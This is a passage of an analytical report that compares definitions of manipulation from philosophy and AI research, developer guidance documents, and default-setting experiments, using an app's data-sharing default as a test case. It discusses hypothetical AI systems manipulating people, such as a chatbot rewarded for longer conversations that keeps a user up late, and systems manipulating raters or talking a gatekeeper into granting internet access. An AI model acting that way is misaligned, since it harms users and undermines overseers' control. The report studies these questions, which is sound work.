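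*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) points out that we can't just ask the system what it is trying to do, because we wouldn't know whether to trust its answer. Sometimes we can rely on a human's intentions instead, as when a scammer has a language model write phishing emails in order to deceive people. But a political campaign might use a model to send thousands of personalised texts, some of them misleading, without any of its staff knowing what they say. Similarly, the chatbot's maker wanted longer conversations and may never have imagined a message like the one the user received.

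Some definitions of intent apply to software without settling whether it has a mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two. Under Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intends an action, roughly, if it took the action, had alternatives, and none of them was better according to its own model of the world and utility function. Under Henry Ashton's most basic definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. These definitions are hard to apply without access to the system's model of the world and utility function, which are usually implicit in a language model.

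A tester could instead change what the system's actions achieve and see whether its behaviour changes to match. If the teasing message stopped working and the chatbot switched to other ways of delaying the user, its behaviour would look planned. This experiment is promising, but it would show only that the chatbot aims to keep her talking. *J* requires that the chatbot regard her curiosity as misplaced, which the experiment would not show.

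Tarsney also has a more basic reason for leaving mental states out. He argues that a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He adds in a note that mental states might still help us predict behaviour, since a system that intends to deceive may do so in a wider range of circumstances than one that deceives without intending to. That seems right, but it is a better reason to study a system's intentions than to include them in the definition of what the system must not do.

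### Benefit to the system

Kenton and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wrote one of the first definitions meant for language models. It combines several of the philosophical accounts, including the pressure account. If *m* is again the influence, in this case something a system communicates, we can write the definition as follows.

Kenton and colleagues classify something an AI system communicates as manipulative if the target registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, provided the response has at least one of three causes. The communication bypassed her rational deliberation, she has adopted a faulty mental state, or she is under pressure because the system penalizes her for not doing what it says.

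The first cause comes from the bypassing account. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what counts as bypassing deliberation, but they include it anyway, so their definition is as vague on this point as the original account. They take the second cause from Noggle but remove the influencer's judgement. Someone else must now decide whether the state is faulty, which in effect replaces *J* with *F* and turns a trickery account into a norm-deviation account. They mention Barnhill's clause about self-interest but leave it out because they want to know about these kinds of influence even when the human benefits.

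They leave out intent because it is difficult to ascribe to existing systems and may be difficult to ascribe to future ones. They had already done the same for deception, adapting a definition from research on animal signals. A biologist can call a bird's false alarm call deceptive without knowing what the bird believes. For manipulation, they also cite Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. Her view supports them less than they suggest, because she still requires some intent.

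Condition (a) does the work that intent would have done. Kenton and colleagues want to separate systematic manipulation, which the system's objective encourages, from mere error. A human manipulator's benefit can be hard to identify, but developers often have a system's objective function and can check whether the target's response would raise its score. Our chatbot clearly satisfies the condition, because it was rewarded for every extra minute. So would a system that manipulated the people who rate its answers into giving it better ratings, which is one of the two dangers that most concern Kenton and colleagues. (The other is a system that talks a human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom, such as access to the internet.)

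In other cases the condition gives odd results. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet. It was trained only to predict that text, so a later user's response may not improve its score. Similarly, if a shop instructs a finished model to sell extended warranties, the shop benefits from each sale, but the model's training never rewarded it for selling anything. Kenton and colleagues allow the system's objective to be inferred instead from how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney replies that this brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences to AI systems, and that relying on the training objective is too narrow.

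Kenton and colleagues concede that the definition is also too broad. It could cover graphic images of the dangers of smoking, a story that plays on the reader's emotions, a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief, or any entertainment with a plot twist. Kenton and colleagues suggest that some of these cases might not count if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment. Condition (a) does little to narrow the definition, because many chatbots are trained on human approval, and a joke that makes the user laugh is likely to earn it.

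They accept this breadth because, for safety, they would rather know about all such behaviour and then decide what to do. This is sensible for a monitoring system, where a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, but as a prohibition the same definition would forbid an assistant from telling a good detective story.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues start with four features, or axes, that a definition of manipulation might use, rather than with a definition itself. They argue that each feature is troublesome.

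A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a causal influence diagram, which has different kinds of node for the system's decisions, important facts about its environment, and what it is trained to maximise. The system has an incentive to control a fact if a path runs from its decisions through that fact to its reward. For the companion chatbot, one path runs from its reply through the user's curiosity to the length of the conversation. Incentives also depend on the period over which the system is trained to maximise reward. A system can't make anyone addicted in a single step, but one that maximises reward over many months could gain by making its users dependent on it.

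An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and a system with random settings could, by a very unlikely accident, behave manipulatively to any degree. Carroll and colleagues still want developers to examine incentives, because they expect incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

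*Intent* is meant to pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The argument against including intent is that nobody agrees on how to measure it or how much of it is enough. To show what happens without it, they imagine a system that behaves in a covert, harmful and incentivised way just once, while trying out actions at random. A definition without intent would call this manipulation, although the system did it more or less by accident. That result seems acceptable, since the user is just as badly off when the behaviour is accidental, and a tester could account for one-off accidents by counting how often the behaviour occurs.

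*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change what she does, believes or prefers. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it because, like Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, they class open influence as either persuasion or coercion. Barnhill's case of Janice and her father counts against both groups' view. Tarsney also rejects the requirement, since advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what they are.

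It is also unclear what the person would have to be unaware of. Carroll and colleagues list how a system makes its decisions, how its developers trained it, and the fact that a system is operating at all. If people had to understand how the system works, almost everything a language model writes would be covert, because even its designers don't fully understand it. Asking people whether they noticed an influence isn't reliable, because they may be mistaken about what the system did and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

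Including *harm* in the definition would bring in the moral judgement that Wood wanted to keep out. One proposal is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it, but this requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. For a system that recommends posts, the alternative might be posts in random or date order, a competitor's recommendations, or no platform at all. People's views also change without any recommender, and might become more polarised. A definition that leaves harm out can be too broad. Some researchers would treat all intentional influence as manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues reply with the example of a system that puts mathematics exercises in the best order for learning. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without that incentive.

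Carroll and colleagues therefore leave the definition largely open, but Tarsney quotes one from them in which a system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human", or another agent, "intentionally and covertly". This definition uses all of the four axes except harm. It comes from the covert-influence account and drops any requirement that the target's state of mind be faulty.

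The words "as if" are meant to avoid claims about the system's mind. Tarsney doubts that they succeed, because a system might push people consistently in one direction even though its behaviour as a whole doesn't look like the pursuit of any coherent set of incentives. His objection does not affect the companion chatbot, which does look as if it is pursuing something. It is more serious for a general-purpose model trained on many kinds of text and feedback.

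### The choice the target would endorse

Tarsney proposes to define manipulation by its effects on the target's choices. The standard is her own view of those choices under what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a choice if she

1. has been presented with all the available information that is relevant to it, and
2. has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is.

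"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. Tarsney wants conditions in which we could actually place somebody, at least approximately, and then find out what she thinks. He doesn't assume the complete information, perfect reasoning or unlimited time that philosophers often imagine. He doesn't even assume that she draws the right conclusions from what she reads.

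A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under these conditions. To write this as a comparison of distances, let *x* be what she would do without the statement, *y* what she does after it, *z* what she would endorse, and *d* the distance between two choices.

> Semi-ideal test: *m* is manipulative with respect to a choice if and only if *m* tends to make *d*(*y*, *z*) greater than *d*(*x*, *z*).

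Suppose the chatbot's user would have logged off at 11.00, but would endorse 10.45 after reading about sleep and thinking it over. The chatbot's message keeps her up until 11.30, so she ends up 45 minutes from the time she would endorse instead of 15. The message therefore counts as manipulative if it tends to have this effect on her.

Tarsney says "endorse" because the semi-ideal version of the user is judging what is appropriate for the actual user, and the two might have reason to do different things. For instance, before she decides, the actual user may need to look up something that the better-informed version already knows.

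Bedtimes lie on a scale, but many choices do not, and Tarsney admits that distance between choices is not a very clear notion. He offers a simpler version that needs only a ranking. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make the person choose an option that, from the semi-ideal vantage point, she would regard as worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen. The two versions can disagree. Suppose a different message sends the user to bed at 10.15, which is 30 minutes before the time she would endorse, when she would otherwise have gone 15 minutes after it. The distance version counts this message as manipulative because it moves her further from the time she would endorse. But she might well think it better to go to bed 30 minutes too early than 15 minutes too late. The ranking version would then not count the message as manipulative, which is the more sensible answer here.

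This test descends from the norm-deviation account. Tarsney has replaced the standard that really applies to the target with the one she would accept after reflection, and he applies it to her choice instead of her state of mind. He drops the influencer's judgement, the target's awareness and the question of how the influence worked. (He also limits the test to statements, meaning linguistic output of any length, so that a default or the position of fruit in a canteen is outside it as he wrote it. Extending it to them would be easy.)

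Tarsney chose a subjective standard because he thinks an objective one would permit paternalism, and might even require it. A system designed to make people believe what the evidence supports might conceal evidence about the side effects of vaccines, so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. One designed to make people act well might exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise. Tarsney takes no position on paternalism in general, but he argues that we should not approve of it in AI systems for the foreseeable future. Telling benign paternalism from malign manipulation would require controversial judgements about which beliefs are justified and what is good for people. In practice, developers or regulators would make those judgements, and the systems would promote the beliefs and values of those developers or regulators. Tarsney says paternalism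 is generally unnecessary where the judgements are not controversial.

His last claim is doubtful. Hardly anyone disputes that smoking is bad for you, yet many people who know this still smoke. Tarsney could answer that many smokers would endorse quitting under semi-ideal conditions, so his test lets an assistant encourage them to quit. But then the test restricts only which choices the assistant leads people to, not how it influences them. Suppose a woman would endorse taking more exercise, and an assistant exaggerates the benefits until she exercises more. Under Tarsney's test, this isn't manipulative with respect to her choice. His parallel test for deception, which compares her beliefs with those she would endorse, would catch the exaggeration. But if the assistant shamed her into exercising without changing any of her beliefs, neither test would catch it.

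Tarsney considers the focus on outcomes an advantage over Kenton and colleagues' definition. He points out that someone might act on an AI system's advice without deliberating, because the system is so trustworthy, and that quick intuitions can lead people to wise choices. He is right that neither case sounds like manipulation. The claim that the method never matters is harder to accept, especially for readers who agree with Renzo that a person can be manipulated into the right choice.

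Evaluators could run the test by comparing people's choices before they used a system, their choices afterwards, and the choices they endorsed in the best approximation of semi-ideal conditions, across many people and a wide range of choices. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and calls it "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He suggests having other AI systems, trained to detect misleading statements, do part of the work.

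Besides cost, another obstacle is that someone must decide which information is relevant and how to order it. Those decisions are themselves choice architecture. If two evaluators prepared different folders on sleep for the same user, she might endorse a different bedtime depending on which one she read.

### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's indifference account, an alternative to the covert-influence account, brings the influencer's method back into the definition. An influencer manipulates a target if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method and doesn't care whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for it. The account is related to Gorin's idea that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. Klenk doesn't require the influence to be hidden or the target to end up in a faulty mental state, so an influencer who leads someone to a true belief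 or a good decision still manipulates her if he doesn't care whether she sees the reasons for it.

The account still mentions an aim, so it doesn't fully avoid the problem of intent. But indifference is the absence of a concern, and it may be easier to show that a system lacks a concern than to show what it believes. For the companion chatbot, we can look at its training. If training rewarded only the length of the conversation, nothing in it favoured replies that gave users a reason to stay. There is then a good case for calling the chatbot indifferent, provided we are willing to say it aims at long conversations.

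Most assistants are harder to classify. People who rate a model's answers often prefer the ones that contain good reasons, but they may also like flattery and a confident tone. A model trained on their ratings is partly indifferent to reasons, and a tester would have to decide how much indifference counts as manipulation. Most of the evidence would also lie outside the conversation, because two models with different training histories could send a user the same message and only one of them would have manipulated her.

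Klenk's account also seems to wrongly count the interview suit as manipulation, because the candidate wants the panel to like him and probably doesn't care whether his suit reveals any reason to give him the job.

### What developers tell their models

Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is, but some developers have already written rules about it into documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed wording. It sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency".

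"Bypass" comes from the bypassing account, and "illegitimate" makes the definition partly moralized. The sentence alone would leave a tester to decide which means are legitimate, but a companion clause partly settles this. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant". It must not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, or try to convince people that something is true by appealing to their self-interest, as a bribe does. Whether an emotional appeal is accurate and relevant is close to the question that *F* covers in the norm-deviation test. A defender of the bypassing account might add the same condition.

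Askell and colleagues add a rule of thumb that it is a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or in a way it expects would upset her if she found out. The first condition resembles the version of the covert-influence account in which manipulators hide their intentions. The second is a little like Tarsney's test, because it involves how a better-informed target would react. But it concerns her reaction to the influence rather than to her choice, and it relies on Claude's prediction of that reaction.

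These clauses are full of the mental terms that Tarsney worked to avoid, as did Kenton and colleagues. Askell and colleagues use such terms deliberately, because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. They wrote the document mainly for Claude to read. A rule addressed to a model is practical in the way Noggle thought the influencer's standard was, if the model has any view of its own to consult. The rule of thumb is much less useful to an outside tester. Askell and colleagues say they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and accept that this makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. They also acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the document.

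The clauses also apply only to what Claude itself sincerely says. Claude does not break them by writing a one-sided persuasive essay at a user's request, and separate rules about avoiding harm cover requests for help manipulating someone else.

OpenAI's equivalent document is its *Model Spec*. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, explains that models should help users make their own best decisions. That involves "avoiding steering users with an agenda" and working to understand the user's goals. The first part focuses on the influencer, as the trickery account does, but it doesn't require a faulty mental state. Steering someone towards a true belief would violate it if the assistant did it to serve an agenda. The part about the user's goals is closer to Tarsney, though he relies on what a user would endorse after reflection rather than the goals they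 happen to have.

The general principles in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include maximizing users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI explains separately that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. This position partly resembles Tarsney's argument against AI paternalism, although OpenAI is discussing which instructions a model should follow. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again in August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) include clearer principles on how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, but no new definition of manipulation.

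## Is a default setting manipulative?

In the first test case, an app comes with data sharing turned on by default. Whether its maker has manipulated the users who keep that setting depends partly on why they keep it.

### Why people keep defaults

One reason people keep defaults is that changing them takes effort. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, point out that this effort is physical and cognitive, and also emotional if the subject is as unpleasant as organ donation. Many people never make the change, even when it would take very little effort.

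People may also treat a default as advice. Someone setting up a new phone might assume the manufacturer has picked settings that suit most owners. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) suggests people follow a rule he calls the Status Quo Heuristic: if you don't know enough to make an informed decision, do nothing. This is often a good rule, particularly if an expert chose the default.

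A third explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than we would value gaining it. A user considering switching off data sharing may focus on the personalised features she would lose, but if sharing had been off by default, she might have focused on the privacy she would lose by switching it on. Keller (2011) lists loss aversion among several overlapping reasons why opt-out policies work.

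The trickery and norm-deviation tests both evaluate a state of mind, *s*, which differs across these explanations. A user who takes the default as advice has a belief that may be false. A loss-averse user has a reluctance that may be out of proportion. But if a user has never opened the settings menu, it is hard to say what the default has made her think or feel. Calling her attention misplaced is a strained way to describe someone who is busy using the app. The same default could therefore produce a faulty mental state in one user and none in another.

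### Johnson and Goldstein's experiment

Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors, using three versions of the question. One group imagined moving to a state where nobody is a donor without signing up (opt-in). Another imagined a state where everybody is a donor unless they decline (opt-out). Both groups could confirm or change their status. A third group had no default and had to choose. *In the Literature* (2005), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, compares the wording given to this third group to a neutral opinion poll.

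The Decision Lab's *How default settings doubled organ donation rates in the US* reports consent rates of 42 percent under opt-in, 82 percent under opt-out and 79 percent with no default. Respondents could change their answer with one click, so Johnson and Goldstein concluded that effort explained little of the difference.

People usually cite this experiment to show how powerful opt-out rules are, but the group with no default suggests something else. If we take what people choose when they have to choose as a guide to what they want, the opt-out default shifted consent by only 3 points, which was not a significant difference. The opt-in default shifted it by 37. The rule that distorted people's choices most was the one already in force in the United States, and presumably nobody adopted it in order to manipulate Americans into keeping their organs. (We shouldn't lean too heavily on the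 79 percent, since a quick answer to a hypothetical question is a long way from semi-ideal conditions.)

Most defaults have a smaller effect than the one in the organ-donation experiment. *Downstream consequences of disclosing defaults* (2021) cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues in which the average effect was *d* = 0.68, meaning that the default moved the average outcome by about two thirds of a standard deviation. By a standard conversion, an effect of that size would raise a consent rate of 40 percent to roughly 70 percent. The gap between opt-in and opt-out in the organ-donation experiment is about 1.0 on the same scale.

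The evidence that defaults change what people agree to is much stronger than the evidence about their effect on donations and lives saved. Decision Science News' *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2004) reports that opt-out countries in Europe have a far higher proportion of potential donors than opt-in countries, but a potential donor in an opt-out country may never have thought about the matter. In *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004), Johnson and Goldstein did report a significantly higher rate of donations under presumed consent. (The abstract has the higher rates in "opt-in countries", evidently by mistake.) A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), concludes that presumed consent is only one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate and how many lives this saves, and stresses investment in the health services that procure the organs.

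### Telling people about the default

In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of an experiment on defaults, Rea writes that policymakers and critics have often assumed defaults work only because people are unaware of them. If that were true, telling people about a default would remove its effect.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested the assumption in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*. They asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatments a person would want if she became too ill to say. In a talk, team member Hagmann (2014) said the participants were 216 *New York Times* readers and 543 of the university's alumni, with an average age of about 50. Participants had to state an overall goal for their care and decide about particular treatments, such as dialysis and cardiopulmonary resuscitation. The researchers told some participants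 about the defaults before they filled in the form and others afterwards, then let them revise their answers. The defaults still affected what people chose.

*Downstream consequences of disclosing defaults* reports a similar result from Bruns and colleagues (2018), who found that the default effect survived every notice they tried, however much detail it gave about the intervention. The paper adds two experiments in which the choices had real consequences and the defaults favoured helping others. Disclosure didn't weaken the default in these either. But participants thought worse of the person who had set the default if they learned of it only after choosing, and not if they learned of it beforehand.

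Some evidence suggests that people do respond to being told about a default. In a conference poster on advance care planning, Chew (2023) reports that disclosing a default affected people's interest in learning how to record their own wishes, and that it did so by triggering psychological reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom. Studies of this kind also tend to use small or imaginary stakes, and participants may take in little of the disclosure. The average effect across everyone who received it could therefore hide a larger effect among those who understood it.

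Still, it isn't very surprising that defaults influence people even when disclosed, because none of the usual explanations for their effect requires secrecy. A user who knows about the default still has to find the setting and change it. If she takes defaults as advice, learning that somebody chose this one deliberately might even make her trust it more. Knowing that a default may have influenced her doesn't tell her what she would have chosen without it.

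This is awkward for the covert-influence account. Suppose the app's maker adds a sentence explaining that sharing is on and that people tend to keep whatever setting they find. Users who read it are aware of the influence, and the others could easily become aware of it, so *A* or *E* is true for everyone and the test now rules out manipulation. But if the experiments are a good guide, nearly as many people go on sharing their data as before.

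A defender of the account could say that this is the right result, because the users now know what they are doing and keeping the setting is up to them. That is fair, but it means that an influence can stop being manipulative without becoming weaker, so a tester who cares how strongly the app steers people would have to measure that separately.

Alan Strudler's version of the account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a different problem. Strudler suggested in 2005 that an influence is manipulative if it works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. If a default works just as well on people who know about it, it doesn't meet this condition, even when it is undisclosed. Strudler presents the condition as sufficient rather than necessary, so he could still call such a default manipulative, but he would need another reason.

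### Feeling free to choose

People given an opt-out default generally report feeling about as much in control of their choice as people given no default. They don't seem to feel threatened by it either. *Downstream consequences of disclosing defaults* describes two earlier studies in which participants rated the threat to their freedom of choice as low, though in one of them a notice raised the ratings when real money was involved.

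These findings suggest that people don't find defaults unpleasant, but they are weaker evidence about whether defaults manipulate, because few people seem to believe that defaults affect their own choices. Someone who hasn't noticed an influence will naturally report feeling free of it. According to the covert-influence account, we should expect the same report from someone who has been successfully manipulated.

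How people react when they find out later may be more informative. Under Anthropic's rule of thumb for its Claude models, it is a warning sign if a person would be upset to learn how the model had influenced her. Participants who thought worse of the designer when they learned about the default too late had a similar reaction, even though earlier notice would probably not have changed their choices.

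### Awareness and resistance

So far, "aware of the default" has covered several things. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, separate three kinds of fact that a person might or might not know. Applied to the app, they are that

- sharing is on by default (an environmental fact),
- this makes her more likely to share (an effect fact), and
- someone set it that way, knowing this, to get her to share (a nudger fact).

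Whether a default counts as covert influence depends on how much she has to know, as it did for the shopper and the sweets by the till. If knowing the first fact is enough to make *A* true, hardly any visible default is covert. If she must also know the default's effect, most defaults are covert for most people.

De Marco and Douglas also find that writers who call a nudge transparent may mean any of four things: the designer would be willing to defend it in public, the designer has disclosed it, the target could easily become aware of it, or the target is aware of it. The last two correspond to *E* and *A*. The first two concern the designer, who can satisfy both without the target learning of the nudge. For example, the app's maker might defend its default at a conference that none of its users attend.

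Many writers want nudges to be transparent because they think nobody can easily resist an influence she can't detect. Yashar Saghai's definition of an easily resistible nudge requires that the target be able to notice the pressure without much effort. De Marco and Douglas think this requirement is a mistake. They imagine Giovanni, a chief executive who has the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the company cafeteria placed at eye level. Jacob, an employee who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and takes that. He has no idea that the placement might influence him or that anyone intended it to. De Marco and Douglas say he has easily resisted the nudge.

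One might object that Jacob had nothing to resist, since he wasn't tempted. So De Marco and Douglas add Liliana, who is on a diet and feels tempted by the snacks. She reminds herself why she is dieting and walks on, knowing no more than Jacob about Giovanni's plan. One might also object that a person resists a nudge only if she means to defy it, which requires knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas reply that resistibility would then hardly matter morally. We would have to object to a cafeteria nudge that a diner could ignore with no difficulty, merely because she couldn't intend to defy it.

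I think they are right about Jacob and Liliana, but both walked into the cafeteria with a firm goal. A default probably has the most influence on people with no settled view, such as a user who has never thought about data sharing. She could switch it off as easily as anyone, but nothing prompts her to, so a notice might make a real difference. The disclosure experiments suggest that it often won't. Together, the cases and the experiments show that people can resist an influence they don't know about and go along with one they do. The claim that hidden influences are the irresistible ones is therefore not a good defense of the covert-influence account.

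### Can a default give someone a reason?

If a default works as advice, it may not bypass deliberation. Neil Levy argued in 2019 that nudges are addressed to our reasoning. In Parmer's summary, a nudge draws our attention to a consideration and disposes us to respond to it as strongly as it deserves. On this view, someone who keeps a default because a knowledgeable person probably chose it has responded to evidence, and *D* is true.

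According to Capasso, in *Manipulation as digital invasion*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit also holds that an opt-out rule for organ donation is not manipulation, because it gives people information and does not distort their options. Capasso thinks that whether a digital nudge wrongs people depends less on transparency than on their power to check and contest it.

Levy's argument has trouble with influences that make something salient that isn't a reason. Parmer's example is a tobacco advertisement that draws attention to the attractive people who smoke. Levy says our reasoning mechanisms misfire in such cases. Parmer replies that we can't judge this answer without knowing more about the mechanisms, since calling them fast, effortless and mostly unconscious describes only their symptoms.

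Parmer therefore offers his own analysis. A nudge is a feature of someone's situation that enables her disposition to decide by a heuristic. She is nudged when something triggers the disposition, and she performs a nudged action if she then acts on it. A default enables people to use the Status Quo Heuristic, but it doesn't trigger it. What triggers it is a person's own judgement that she doesn't know enough to decide. (This suggests an unpleasant trick. A maker who wants a default to stick can give the switch a label so vague that nobody feels able to make an informed choice.)

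On this analysis, a nudged person can reason well. Parmer sets three conditions for responsible nudging: the heuristic the nudge relies on should be a good rule for the situation, using it should involve the person's own view of her reasons, and she should be able to set it aside if she sees a better reason to act differently. Keeping a default is a good rule when the default conveys an expert's recommendation, and a poor one when the default is accidental or serves whoever set it. A data-sharing default that mainly benefits the app's maker fails the first condition.

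However, a default can meet all three conditions and still be manipulative. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, by the tills. Customers take the first snack that is good enough, which is sensible, and see no reason to walk on and compare. Parmer calls this manipulation and says that it works *because* the customers reason well. If Parmer is right, the bypassing test gives the wrong answer. The case is also a problem for the trickery and norm-deviation accounts, because the customers correctly believe that the snack is good enough. The only fault we can find in them is that they have perhaps paid attention to the wrong shelf.

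### The app in numbers

Suppose the app has 1,000 users and we know what each would choose in different conditions. The figures below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a smaller group also belongs to the larger ones. The two columns describe versions of the app that differ only in what the maker does with the data.

| Invented figures, out of 1,000 users | Maker sells the data to advertisers | Maker uses the data to fix crashes |
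|---|---|---|
| Share when sharing is on by default | 900 | 900 |
| Share when they must choose, with no default | 300 | 300 |
| Would choose to share under semi-ideal conditions | 200 | 850 |
| Have the wrong setting with the default | 700 | 50 |
| Have the wrong setting with no default | 100 | 550 |

A user has the "wrong" setting if she would reject it under semi-ideal conditions. Johnson and Goldstein pointed out that a donation rule can misclassify people by missing willing donors or by enrolling people against their wishes. The last two rows show counts of both kinds of error.

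In both versions, 600 people share their data only because of the default. If the data go to advertisers, the default moves all 600 away from the choice they would endorse, but if the data are used to fix crashes, it moves 550 of them towards that choice. If we extend Tarsney's test from statements to settings, it would therefore tend to classify the default as manipulative in the first version but not in the second.

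The maker could find the 900 and the 300 by testing the app with and without a default, and these figures are the same in both versions. The versions differ in the third row, which the maker cannot learn from any record of what users do. The 900 figure is very weak evidence of what users want. People seem to understand this about defaults in medicine. In a conference poster, Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) report that when patients completed an advance directive with comfort care pre-selected, rather than one with no defaults, the odds that others would override their preferences rose by about 30 percent. They attribute the effect to reduced confidence.

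### Changing one fact at a time

The four tests apply to individuals, so this example uses one of the 600 users of the version that sells data to advertisers. During set-up she sees a switch labelled "Share usage data", already on. She assumes that the maker has chosen what is best for people like her, and taps "Continue" without thinking about it. Her assumption is false, because sharing does her no good and reduces her privacy. The maker knows this and is counting on her mistake. She doesn't know that defaults influence people, and nothing in the app would help her find out.

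We can now change one fact and leave the rest as they are.

- **The designer's belief.** The maker sincerely thinks that sharing is good for users.
- **Disclosure.** A notice explains that sharing is on, that people tend to keep defaults, and that the maker chose this one for that reason. She reads it but still assumes that sharing is good for her, and keeps it on.
- **The user's real interest.** The engineers have quietly begun using the data only to fix crashes that plague her phone, so sharing *is* good for her. The maker's managers, who chose the default, haven't heard and still think it isn't.
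- **A default nobody chose.** An engineer left the switch on by accident after testing the app.

| | Bypassing | Covert influence | Trickery | Norm deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | manipulative | not ruled out | manipulative | manipulative |
| Designer thinks sharing is good for her | manipulative | not ruled out | **not manipulative** | manipulative |
| Notice explains the default | manipulative | **ruled out** | manipulative | manipulative |
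| Sharing is good for her | manipulative | not ruled out | manipulative | **not manipulative** |
| Nobody chose the default | manipulative | not ruled out | **not manipulative** | manipulative |

If the maker thinks sharing is good for her, *J* is false and the trickery account no longer classifies the default as manipulative. The norm-deviation account still does, because her belief is still mistaken. If sharing really is good for her, her belief is true and *F* is false, so only the trickery account classifies the default as manipulative, because the maker is still cynical.

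None of the changes affects the bypassing verdict, because none alters what the user thinks between seeing the switch and tapping "Continue". The verdicts in that column also depend on the assumption that tapping "Continue" without a thought involves no deliberation. Levy would probably disagree, and if he is right, every verdict in the column should be "not manipulative". For one user's verdict to change, she would have to respond differently, for instance by stopping to weigh the setting. A tester who examined only the app couldn't tell whether she had.

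In the case of the accidental default, the norm-deviation test as this report states it implies that the maker has manipulated its users by forgetting to change a setting, which sounds wrong. Hanna and Renzo avoid this result by requiring intention. Parmer would say that the accidental default is still a nudge and that users can be nudged by it, although nobody is nudging them. Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys, whose definition Parmer quotes, would not call it a nudge, because they count only deliberate changes.

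An accidental default can also become deliberate. Suppose a manager notices the unexpected flow of data a month later, realises why users are sharing it, and decides to leave the switch alone. The company is now using the default to maintain a belief it knows is false, so the default plausibly counts as manipulative again on the trickery account, though nothing has changed on anyone's phone. The case is harder to classify if software tries both settings on different users and automatically keeps the one that brings in more data. Somebody decided to run the trial, but perhaps nobody formed a view about what users would believe.

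### If some default is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging often reply that designers cannot avoid influencing people. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. Johnson and Goldstein make the same point about donation policy, which always needs a rule for people who do nothing. Defenders conclude that because some influence is inevitable, deliberately choosing a good influence can't be manipulative.

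The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about a man called Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. A rival for the job is in the same car. Jones takes advantage of the crush to bump him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, the fact that people will always be subject to some non-rational influences does not by itself entitle anyone to use such influences on purpose. (The encyclopedia credits Thomas Douglass and Renzo with similar arguments.)

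The story refutes the argument in its simple form, but it doesn't show that every deliberate use of an unavoidable influence is wrong. Jones's bump is objectionable mainly because of what he wants it to do. A passenger who can't help leaning on someone, and chooses the sturdiest person nearby, also uses the crush deliberately, and nobody would complain. A designer who knows how defaults work can hardly set one without some idea of its effect. If that were enough for manipulation, a rule against manipulation would prohibit all default settings.

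None of the four tests depends directly on whether the influence was avoidable. Unavoidability could change a verdict only by changing a fact that a test does depend on, and it doesn't seem to change any of them. The user's belief is just as false, and the influence just as hidden, even if the maker had to choose some setting. Unavoidability may well affect how much we blame the maker, but that belongs to the evaluation question.

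A default can sometimes be avoided. Johnson and Goldstein's experiment included a group with no default. An app can likewise require users to choose "yes" or "no" before they continue, and Parmer points out that nobody can use the Status Quo Heuristic if doing nothing isn't an option. Forcing a choice for every setting would be too tiresome, so most settings will need a default. But the maker who sells data to advertisers could have set this one to "off". Even if no user ever changed it, 200 people would then have a setting they would reject on reflection, instead of 700.

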